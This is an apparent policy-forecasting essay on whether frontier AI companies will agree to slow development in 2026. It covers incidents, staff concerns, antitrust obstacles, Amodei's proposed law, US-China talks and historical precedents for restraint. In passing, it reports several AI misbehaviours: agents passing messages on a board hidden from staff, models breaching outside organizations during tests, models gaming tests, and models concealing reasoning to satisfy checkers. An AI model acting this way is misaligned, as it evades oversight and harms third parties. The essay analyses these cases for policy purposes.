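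The companies' safeguards did become more alike. Both companies built systems that monitor a model's actions and can halt its work, isolated their training environments from the internet, and invited METR to investigate. These measures come closer to a shared standard than any public promise about pace does, but each company could adopt them without trusting the other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

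### From alarm to agreement

OpenAI disclosed the July attack on July 21, and the employees' statement came a week later. On August 31 Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". Amodei's first essay and the White House Accord followed in September. More than four months after the attack, no group of developers had agreed to limit its pace of development.

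An incident at one company can even make a joint slowdown harder to arrange. While that company is stopped, its rivals have time to gain ground and less reason to accept equal terms. They can also advertise themselves as safer. Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that had forced OpenAI to stop, and Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety. A common standard would reduce the advantage of a company that wins customers by being safer than its rival.

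Incidents that hit several companies at about the same time should do more for an agreement than an incident at one company, because they remove the advantage of having been spared and make the companies' losses from stopping more equal. The summer of 2026 came close to this, when both leading companies had incidents and paused. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it about as much as Anthropic's delay had slowed Anthropic. OpenAI's disclosed training halts total 25 days, against at least 42 for Anthropic, but OpenAI's total leaves out the extra time its largest run was on hold. If the companies' losses are similar, each could accept a shared limit without asking the other to make up for past restraint.

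### What staff know

Employees matter to a forecast partly because they see models that outsiders can't. On November 24, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes concerns that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to game them, and that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning and offer explanations meant to satisfy the people checking them.

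Some of the employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that several feared executives had become "out of touch with the severity of safety risks" and would put profit first.

Many outlets repeated this story, but all relied on the same Axios reporting, so the repetition isn't additional evidence. The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't judge how typical they were. The companies' replies are more informative, because neither dismissed the concern. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Six days later Anthropic announced that it was holding back some newer models. The Axios report can't have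 caused the pretraining delay if that delay was already in the October prospectus, but it was an early sign of the hold on releases.

Many employees stay quiet for fear of losing influence. In 2024 Gladstone AI, which wrote a report on AI risks for the US State Department, collected private concerns from staff at the leading laboratories. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said in TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* that many of them expected to lose their say in key decisions if they spoke publicly. Silence from staff is therefore weak evidence that all is well, and a sudden willingness to talk to reporters is worth noticing.

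### What staff can do

Frontier companies depend on a small number of researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without the August pause even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and two other senior people who had worked on safety or alignment. Axios did not report their reasons, so they may not all have left in protest.

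Staff threats to quit can give a company reason to accept a short pause, but hardly a long one. Suppose, with invented figures, that refusing to pause makes a core team 10 percentage points more likely to quit, and that replacing the team would delay the next model by two months. Refusing then causes an expected delay of 0.2 months, or six days, so a company that cared only about speed would pause for up to six days to keep its team. It would accept a six-week pause only if refusing made the team about 70 points more likely to quit. The threat is stronger when the team would join a rival, because that would also speed up the rival.

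Resignations can also weaken the pressure for caution. People who leave over safety are no longer in the meetings where managers decide whether to stop, and their replacements may worry less. Holod's *СМИ* (2025) reported, citing Axios, that at least ten people had left leading AI companies over the technology's dangers by June 2025. No leading developer paused training in response that year.

The employees' statement of July 2026 had a different purpose. John Schulman signed it because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters in an assurance game, where a developer that wants to slow down will do so only if it believes its rivals want to as well. Private worry within each of four companies doesn't change any company's estimate of the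 others, but a public statement signed by the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI might.

It is unclear how much the statement should change that estimate. The signatories chose to sign, and nobody knows how many colleagues read the statement and declined. Their signatures cannot commit any company to slow down. Altman said that OpenAI helped shape the wording. That makes the statement less useful as a sign of pressure from staff, although it may be more useful as a sign of what OpenAI's management would tolerate.

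Some in the industry credited the statement with the summer pauses. Roon, a commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked on X whether they were a "Pacing the frontier success story". But OpenAI restricted its research runs immediately after the attack, before the statement existed. The statement may still have helped lengthen the pauses or persuade the companies to publicize them, and OpenAI borrowed the word "pacing" for the title of its August post.

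### Danger and the belief in danger

The events of 2026 suggest that danger has little effect on developers until they notice it. For months before the July attack, OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages on a board the staff did not know about, and nobody stopped anything. Anthropic's models had breached outside organizations in misconfigured tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The company found out when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs in the summer. The date an incident is discovered is therefore a better predictor of pauses than the date it occurred, and the date it is disclosed is better still for predicting what rivals do.

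A less harmful incident can also bring a stronger response. The July attack compromised real companies, but OpenAI's first response covered only certain research runs. In September, a model sent queries to a chatbot. OpenAI judged this less serious than earlier incidents, but it stopped all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models because two months of bad news had lowered its tolerance.

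Belief in danger alone does not predict an agreement either. By mid-2025, Musk put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 20 percent and Amodei put it at 10 to 25 percent, according to Holod. Their companies kept racing. If leaders' stated odds of catastrophe were a good indicator, a slowdown should have come a year earlier. Three other beliefs seem to have changed more by 2026: that the danger was months away, that extra time would make models safer, and that rivals had begun to think the same.

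A leader who fears catastrophe may race harder if he thinks his rivals are more careless. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the LessWrong post, illustrates this with an 80 percent chance that things go well if a cautious company builds the most powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. Suppose the cautious company has a 30 percent chance of getting there first. If it races, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60, or 66 percent. If it stops alone, the chance falls to 60 percent.

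Suppose instead that the company joins a slowdown that cuts its chance of being first from 30 percent to 10. If nothing else changes, the chance of a good outcome falls to 62 percent, so the company gains if the extra time makes everyone's AI more than four percentage points safer. A leader who cares only about the outcome for humanity would give up at most five points of his chance of winning for each point of safety, compared with a third of a point for the developer in the earlier example that cared only about its own profits.

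These odds are a commenter's guesses, and the calculation leaves out cheating. They still help explain why Amodei can call stopping undesirable while asking for a limit that binds everyone. They also give forecasters a reason to note whether leaders describe their rivals as reckless or as facing the same problem. No company in the twelve cases gave a rival's pause as a reason for its own. If one did, that would be better evidence of a coming agreement than another frightening incident.

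## Government signals: competition law, legislation and relations with China

Competing companies that agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law, even if they think those products are dangerous. A government can remove that obstacle or order developers to slow down. As of December 3, 2026, the US government had done neither. Its competition officials doubted that AI companies needed special treatment, and President Trump opposed a slowdown outright.

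### Why a joint pause may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are the standard example. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a coordinated pause resembles one because rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

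Safety may not work as a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition gives better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who were not party to any transaction. A company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, class actions, and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

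Suppose, with invented figures, that customers could prove $10 billion in losses from a joint pause and that a developer saw a 20 percent chance of losing the case. With damages tripled, the expected cost would be 0.2 × 3 × $10 billion, or $6 billion, more than the estimated $3.7 billion that a month's delay would cost Anthropic. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow progress, although they had announced no agreement.

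Commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties make a pause more credible and help it hold, but Felstead points out that a plaintiff in a competition case would also use them to prove that an agreement exists.

Competition lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as part of a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could have emphasized shared safety protocols and treated slower releases as a side effect.

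Lawyers who take Bergmayer's view would probably call the first real agreement a safety standard. OpenAI's November proposal, which includes common capability thresholds and required safeguards, already resembles a standard more than a pause. A forecasting question that counts only agreements to "pause" or "slow down" could therefore miss the first real agreement.

AI developers could also face charges under European competition law if they agreed on a level of safety and promised not to exceed it. In a similar case, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The Commission doesn't have to prove a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports, in a discussion of pricing software, that a concerted practice or an exchange of information is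 enough. Two developers that privately compared training plans and then slowed down separately might therefore be at risk without signing anything.

### Which forms of cooperation are safer

Not all cooperation on safety carries this risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms of cooperation: joint testing, incident reports, exchanges of safety methods, shared computing power, common standards and pauses. Some of these already happen. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot test of their models' alignment, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members.

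The table ranks the main forms by legal risk in the United States. The ranking is an interpretation of Felstead's two papers and of Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

| Form of cooperation | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone to pause | Low | No agreement exists |
| Sharing threats, incidents and defenses | Low | It resembles the cybersecurity sharing that officials already accept |
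| Joint tests and common standards | Low to moderate | They can help competition, but can also shut out smaller firms |
| Separate contracts with one auditor that triggers pauses | Moderate to high | One company's failed test stops another company's work |
| Direct agreement on training pace or release dates | High | A court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |

The forms of cooperation with the least legal risk, such as sharing incident reports, also do the least to slow companies down. More sharing of these reports is therefore weak evidence that the companies are close to agreeing on a joint limit.

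### What would clear the way

AI companies have sought more antitrust protection than the authorities want to give. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked in September for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October 7, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

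Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department. He said on September 15 that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, also thought existing law was sufficient, but promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern.

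Woodward suggested one model for official guidance, a 2014 statement by the two agencies on sharing information about cyberattacks. The statement reassured companies about exchanging technical details of threats, but not about exchanging prices, output or strategic plans. Mondaq's article notes that such reassurance does not necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development. Guidance that copied the 2014 statement would therefore make sharing warnings easier but leave a joint slowdown about as legally risky as before.

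A company can also describe a proposed arrangement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked competition experts about agreements to slow the rollout of new AI capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt review letters, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One respondent cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

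The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the two agencies are also updating their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they last issued in 2000. Felstead wants the new guidelines to specify when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason. That would help, and courts may find federal guidance persuasive, but it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. An older statute on joint research protects pacing agreements only in part, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

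Informal encouragement from the White House would offer even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and approval of a joint scheme did not make it lawful.

Only Congress can fully remove the antitrust obstacle, either by exempting certain agreements or by ordering developers to slow down. Felstead prefers an order, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring, but he considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

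A request for a review letter on a specific limit to training or releases would be a strong sign that developers were serious, because they would have to show a written plan to the officials who could sue them over it. A company interested only in publicity would have little reason to do that.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of November 30 outlines a law that would require developers to accept limits. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the parts of the law, which would affect the pace of development in different ways.

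| Principle | What the law would require | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or deploys one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Little |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by agencies or licensed outsiders for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks; power to block a release or internal training | Could stop a particular model |
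| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access for outside assessors | None directly, but it would help reveal breaches |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model may help improve later ones | Slows the feedback from one model to the next |
| Pacing the frontier | Power to block training or deployment past capability thresholds without matching safeguards | Ties the whole industry's pace to safety |

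Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes Amodei's proposal that a competent agency could extend the wait substantially. According to Freedom Bunker, he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

During the wait, researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them g times as fast, a wait of w days sets them back by w(1 − 1/g) days of progress at the new speed. With a 90-day wait, that is 15 days if the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, 45 days if it doubles the speed and 60 days if it triples it. The rule therefore has little effect while AI speeds up research only slightly, but slows developers more as the speedup grows.

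### How a law changes the game

A private agreement works only if each developer expects the others to keep it. A law with real penalties makes that expectation less important. In the earlier assurance game, which has no law, a developer slows only if it thinks the probability that its rivals will slow is at least 4/6, or about 0.67.

If E is the expected penalty for racing (the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught), the required probability becomes (4 − E)/6. It falls to 0.5 when E is 1 and to zero when E is 4, at which point the developer does best by slowing even if it expects every rival to cheat.

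A penalty can also solve a prisoner's dilemma. If a developer gets a payoff of 12 from racing while the others slow, and 10 from slowing with them, it will race even if it trusts them to slow. An expected penalty above 2 turns this into an assurance game, in which slowing is the better choice if the others slow. A penalty above 4 makes slowing better whatever the others do. Each developer's decision then depends mainly on whether it expects the regulator to catch it racing, rather than on whether it trusts its rivals.

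A regulator that caught half of all breaches would have to fine Anthropic more than $7.4 billion for each month of cheating to outweigh the $3.7 billion that a month's delay might cost the company. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The power to block models would be a stronger deterrent. If a month's block costs about as much as a month's delay, the same regulator would need to block a developer's models for at least two months for each month of cheating.

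The prospect of a law can make a private agreement either less or more likely. A developer that expects Congress to impose common limits next year has less reason to sign a legally risky pact this year. But a developer that fears a harsher law, such as the ban on superintelligence that Casar and Sanders propose, may want a voluntary pact to show that the industry can control itself. A bill's progress should therefore be clearer evidence for a binding law than for a private deal.

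### The charge that the rules favor large companies

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has made the most detailed case against Amodei's approach. In October he said that a bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He mainly objected to the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations. Leading models use about 10²⁷, which is 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks argued on November 30 that large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, and that a start-up adapting an openly available model above the threshold would presumably face all the rules.

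Whether Sacks is right depends on the rest of the bill's definition. Anthropic's June framework used the same threshold but covered only developers that also had large AI revenue or research spending. Few start-ups would be covered if the bill keeps that condition, but Sacks has a strong point if it doesn't. He has conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, so a higher threshold might reduce his opposition.

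Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who distrusts the regulator, has the opposite objection. He thinks rules aimed only at frontier laboratories would let established companies write them and keep newcomers out. No threshold can satisfy both men, because raising it to spare small companies would let the largest ones write the rules.

Sacks also says that advance approval would create a queue. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him in August calling the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American driver licensing offices known for long waits. He predicted that China would win as a result. This objection applies to mandatory testing before release, but much less to the 60- to 90-day wait, which would restrict using a model to build later models but not selling it.

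Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure instead. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when he dared the two companies in September to pace themselves, he also told them to stop asking for a suspension of competition law or for an approval process that overrides liability. Amodei replies that companies should remain liable even when they comply with safety rules, but that liability alone is not enough. Liability may also fall short because a company can't pay more than it owns, so it has too little incentive to avoid a catastrophe that would cost far more than the company is worth.

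Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws. A company that wanted the law to protect it would be more likely to ask for a single federal standard and protection from lawsuits, so his position counts against the charge of regulatory capture. However, Sacks accuses Anthropic's lobbyists of pushing for something different in private. The text of a bill will be better evidence than either man's account.

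The argument that AI companies are seeking regulatory capture is stronger when they ask for both regulation and an exemption from competition law, because the exemption would let them coordinate while the rules burdened newcomers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes structured safety talks instead. If a law set the pace of development, companies would not need an exemption.

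### Congress and the president

Amodei calls his principles an "early outline". AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republican majority, but Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said that AI would be a top priority. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed by January will lapse, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

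The main obstacle to a binding law is the president's veto. Congress can override it only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation, and that a bipartisan approach was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the consequences of doing nothing. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a binding law needs either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

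Trump has given little sign that he would support a slowdown. In late September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and AP's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* reported a similar promise on September 29. He argues that strict rules would slow American progress and let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

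Although Trump opposes a general slowdown, his administration has held back particular models. In June it used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models offline, and it reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiations. They would prefer a new expert agency with clear rules. Trump's opposition to a general slowdown is therefore poor evidence against another short, targeted order, which could come quickly and without Congress.

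### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Nvidia and the five leading American developers. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

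Days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (October 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have since let in embedded evaluators, although Anthropic had committed to this before the accord.

Amodei welcomed the accord but says that one company breaking voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. The accord sets no limit on the pace of AI development, so Meta could sign it while rejecting a joint slowdown, and a signature is weak evidence that a company is willing to slow down. The accord would be more useful to forecasters if the signatories used it to agree on a common measure of capability, or if Clayton's office published which companies had complied.

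### Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the White House announced on September 25 that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

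An incident channel can stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack, but it does not limit how fast anyone builds such systems. Limits could come up in the dialogue with China. Useful signs for a forecaster would be a published agenda that mentions training or capability limits, and technical experts on both delegations, because verifying a limit would require their work. Regular meetings without either would be weak evidence that a slowdown is likely.

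Amodei wants export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment alongside cooperation with China. He would also cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centers and act against distillation. Mowshowitz identifies three bills behind this part of the plan: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

If these controls lengthen the American lead, American developers can slow down for longer without China's consent. But the controls also hinder a joint slowdown, because they support the view in Chinese state media that pacing is a way to hold China back. No leading Chinese developer has publicly endorsed a joint limit. A government that wanted a treaty might offer to relax the controls in return for verified limits, whereas Amodei would keep them in place.

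### What each outcome requires

Government action is necessary for some forms of restraint and only helpful for others. The table applies to the years when Trump is in office.

| Outcome | Government action it needs | Position on December 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | None | Has already happened |
| Parallel slowdown | None, if companies do not coordinate their plans | Partly happened in the summer |
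| Conditional commitments | None strictly, but official reassurance would help a lot | Justice Department open to meetings |
| Verified agreement among American companies | In practice, a review letter or guidance that covers limits on pace | Officials doubt the need for an exemption |
| Binding American law | Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers | Outline only |
| Treaty with China | Consent of both governments | Incident channel and dialogue |

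A forecaster should treat legal clearance as close to necessary for a verified agreement, since the companies have spent months asking for protection first, though companies frightened enough could sign without it and fight the lawsuits. The Justice Department's attitude therefore matters more to a private deal than the president's general dislike of slowing down, while the president's view matters more to a law or a treaty.

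A treaty, or any global pact of the kind the UK prime minister has proposed, would need China's consent, but a short American slowdown would not. Under Amodei's rule, a slowdown needs China's consent once it would use up the American lead, so a forecaster who lowers their estimate of that lead should also lower their estimate of the longest slowdown American companies would accept without China.

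## How often rivals have agreed to hold back in other fields

Navies, chemical companies, cigarette makers and biologists have all accepted shared limits on things they did in competition with one another. Their record gives a forecaster a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in comparable cases. Famous successes are overrepresented in any collection of cases, because nobody has a list of every attempt and failed talks leave few records. The cases below are well documented and cover the main ways of binding rivals, through a voluntary promise, a treaty or a law. They also include later failures by some of the groups that first succeeded.

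### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a pioneer of the technique, postponed the next step in his own research after a colleague warned that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might endanger laboratory staff, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In April 1974, he gathered a small group of scientists to discuss a wider halt.

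In their letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They asked only for care with a third kind, which put animal genes into bacteria. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who led the field and so had a lot to lose by waiting.

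The National Library of Medicine and Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, both describe the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments as universally observed. But nobody inspected laboratories, neither account explains how anyone checked, and Berg organized the moratorium himself. Scientists had little to gain by cheating, because they earn credit by publishing, and publishing the experiment would have exposed them.

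The halt to some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, with some dissent, to resume the work under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health issued in July 1976. The guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and protective clothing. Amodei and Altman want to match capability thresholds to safeguards in much the same way. The institutes paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. They relaxed them within a few years as experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

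Berg thought the process worked because the scientists raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a lasting opposition formed. He doubted it would work for later disputes, which he saw as "often beset with economic self-interest".

Biologists were less successful at holding back from heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants would inherit. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to make babies this way until the technique was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but raised no public alarm. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a global moratorium of perhaps five years.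 Other leading scientists preferred strict regulation, and no international moratorium followed.

Restraint on creating gene-edited babies nearly held, with almost everyone holding back without a formal agreement. But one scientist, He Jiankui, was enough to break the norm, and the public learned of it only after the birth. A Chinese court later jailed him for three years. By 2025 start-ups were raising money to develop the technique, the kind of commercial interest Berg had worried about.

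### Four naval conferences

The best evidence on how often rivals agree to hold back comes from the United States, Britain and Japan, because they tried to agree on naval limits four times in 15 years and historians have studied both the failures and the successes. These three were the only major naval powers after the First World War, according to 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia.

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy less. The three main powers agreed to scrap or cancel 70 ships between them. Negotiations took about 90 days, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute.

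Japan disliked its smaller share but accepted it after the United States and Britain agreed to limit the fortification of their Pacific bases, which compensated Japan by making an American attack harder. American code-breakers had read Japanese cables and confirmed which ratio Tokyo would accept, so the Americans had less reason to fear asking too much. The United States could also threaten to outbuild everyone. President Warren Harding planned to say "God damn you, it's a race!" if talking sweetly failed.

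The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. The navies scrapped ships as the treaty required, then competed in building cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit. Similarly, if an agreement limited how low a model's perplexity could go, AI developers could compete in the training that follows pretraining.

| Conference | Did the three rivals agree? | Who led the talks | What decided the result |
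|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1921–22 | Yes | Senior ministers | Savings, and concessions to Japan |
| Geneva, 1927 | No | A second-level American delegation | A quarrel over cruisers; each side misjudged the others |
| London, 1930 | Yes | Britain's prime minister and American cabinet members | The Depression, and a compromise on cruisers |
| London, 1935–36 | No | An American admiral and a diplomat | Japan demanded equality |

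Both successes came when governments wanted to save money and sent their most senior people. The delegates' seniority may be a result of leaders' optimism as well as a cause of success, since politicians avoid conferences they expect to fail, but it is a useful indicator either way.

The Washington Naval Treaty's limits expired at the end of 1936, almost 15 years after it was signed. Japan had openly withdrawn, and the U.S. Naval Institute attributes the collapse to changes in ideas, economics and politics. By then governments thought spending on warships helped their economies, and they saw the size of a navy as a measure of national status.

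### Two industries that had something to gain

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Producers resisted regulation for years. In 1986 the largest, DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, supported an international limit and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The substitutes were more expensive, so a company that switched alone would have lost customers to rivals selling CFCs. A common limit removed that risk and gave an advantage to whichever company was ahead on substitutes. European producers were less eager for a limit.

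Formal negotiations on the Montreal Protocol began in December 1986, and governments signed it in September 1987. Industrialized countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and later agreed to phase them out almost completely by 1996. Governments report production and trade every year. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made it expensive to stay out. Since 1990, a fund has helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every country has joined, and the treaty is still in force.

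Monitoring under the ozone treaty has been slow. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the rise to eastern China. The lag of about six years did little lasting harm to the treaty, but AI developers that expect a decisive win within a year or two could not tolerate such a delay in detecting violations.

The AI equivalent of DuPont would be a company that was ahead on safeguards and would gain if everyone had to use them. OpenAI, which spends heavily on monitoring its models, has this kind of interest. Historians disagree about how much DuPont's commercial interest explains the Montreal Protocol, since the scientific evidence and the threat of lawsuits were also growing.

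Congress made American cigarette companies stop advertising on radio and television, but they had little reason to object. Since 1967 federal regulators had required broadcasters who carried cigarette commercials to give airtime to anti-smoking messages. The six big companies mostly used advertising to take customers from one another, so each would save money if all stopped. In July 1969 the industry told a Senate subcommittee that it was willing to stop broadcast advertising if Congress protected it from competition law. Congress instead banned the commercials in April 1970, effective January 2, 1971.

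Anyone with a television could check whether cigarette companies were complying with the US ban on broadcast advertising. Broadcasters, who lost the revenue, failed to overturn the ban in court, and it remains in force. The companies cut their spending on advertising and promotion by roughly 30 percent in 1971, but Americans smoked slightly more per person over the next two years, when there were also fewer anti-smoking messages on the air. This restraint among rivals was easy to arrange partly because it did little to reduce their sales.

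Like the AI leaders in late 2026, the cigarette companies in 1969 publicly supported a joint limit and asked for legal protection. They got a law nine months later, but Congress and the president were willing to act then, whereas Trump opposes a slowdown.

### What breaks agreements to restrain output

Cartels, in which competing companies agree to raise prices or limit output, offer far more cases than treaties do. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compares studies covering hundreds of cartels and reports average lifetimes of 3.7 to 10 years, with about five years typical. Economists once expected cartels to collapse quickly because each member gains by cheating. Many did break up in less than a year, but some lasted for decades. The longest average came from Japanese export cartels with government support.

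They also examined 19 industries in detail, covering about 50 separate cartels. The nearest AI equivalents, in the right-hand column below, are interpretations.

| What ended the cartel | Share of cases | Equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Entry by outsiders | Just over a third | Makers of open models or Chinese developers catch up |
| Failure to agree on new terms | About a quarter | The members' relative strength changes |
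| War and similar shocks | 15% | A crisis between the United States and China |
| Legal action | A little over 10% | A competition lawsuit |
| Cheating | Under 10% | Secret training |

Other studies attribute a larger share of breakdowns to internal conflict, from about a quarter to more than half, but they count cheating and open disagreement together. If AI followed the pattern in the 19 industries, a slowdown would be more likely to fail because an outsider caught up or the members wanted new terms, neither of which evaluators would prevent, than because a member trained a model in secret.

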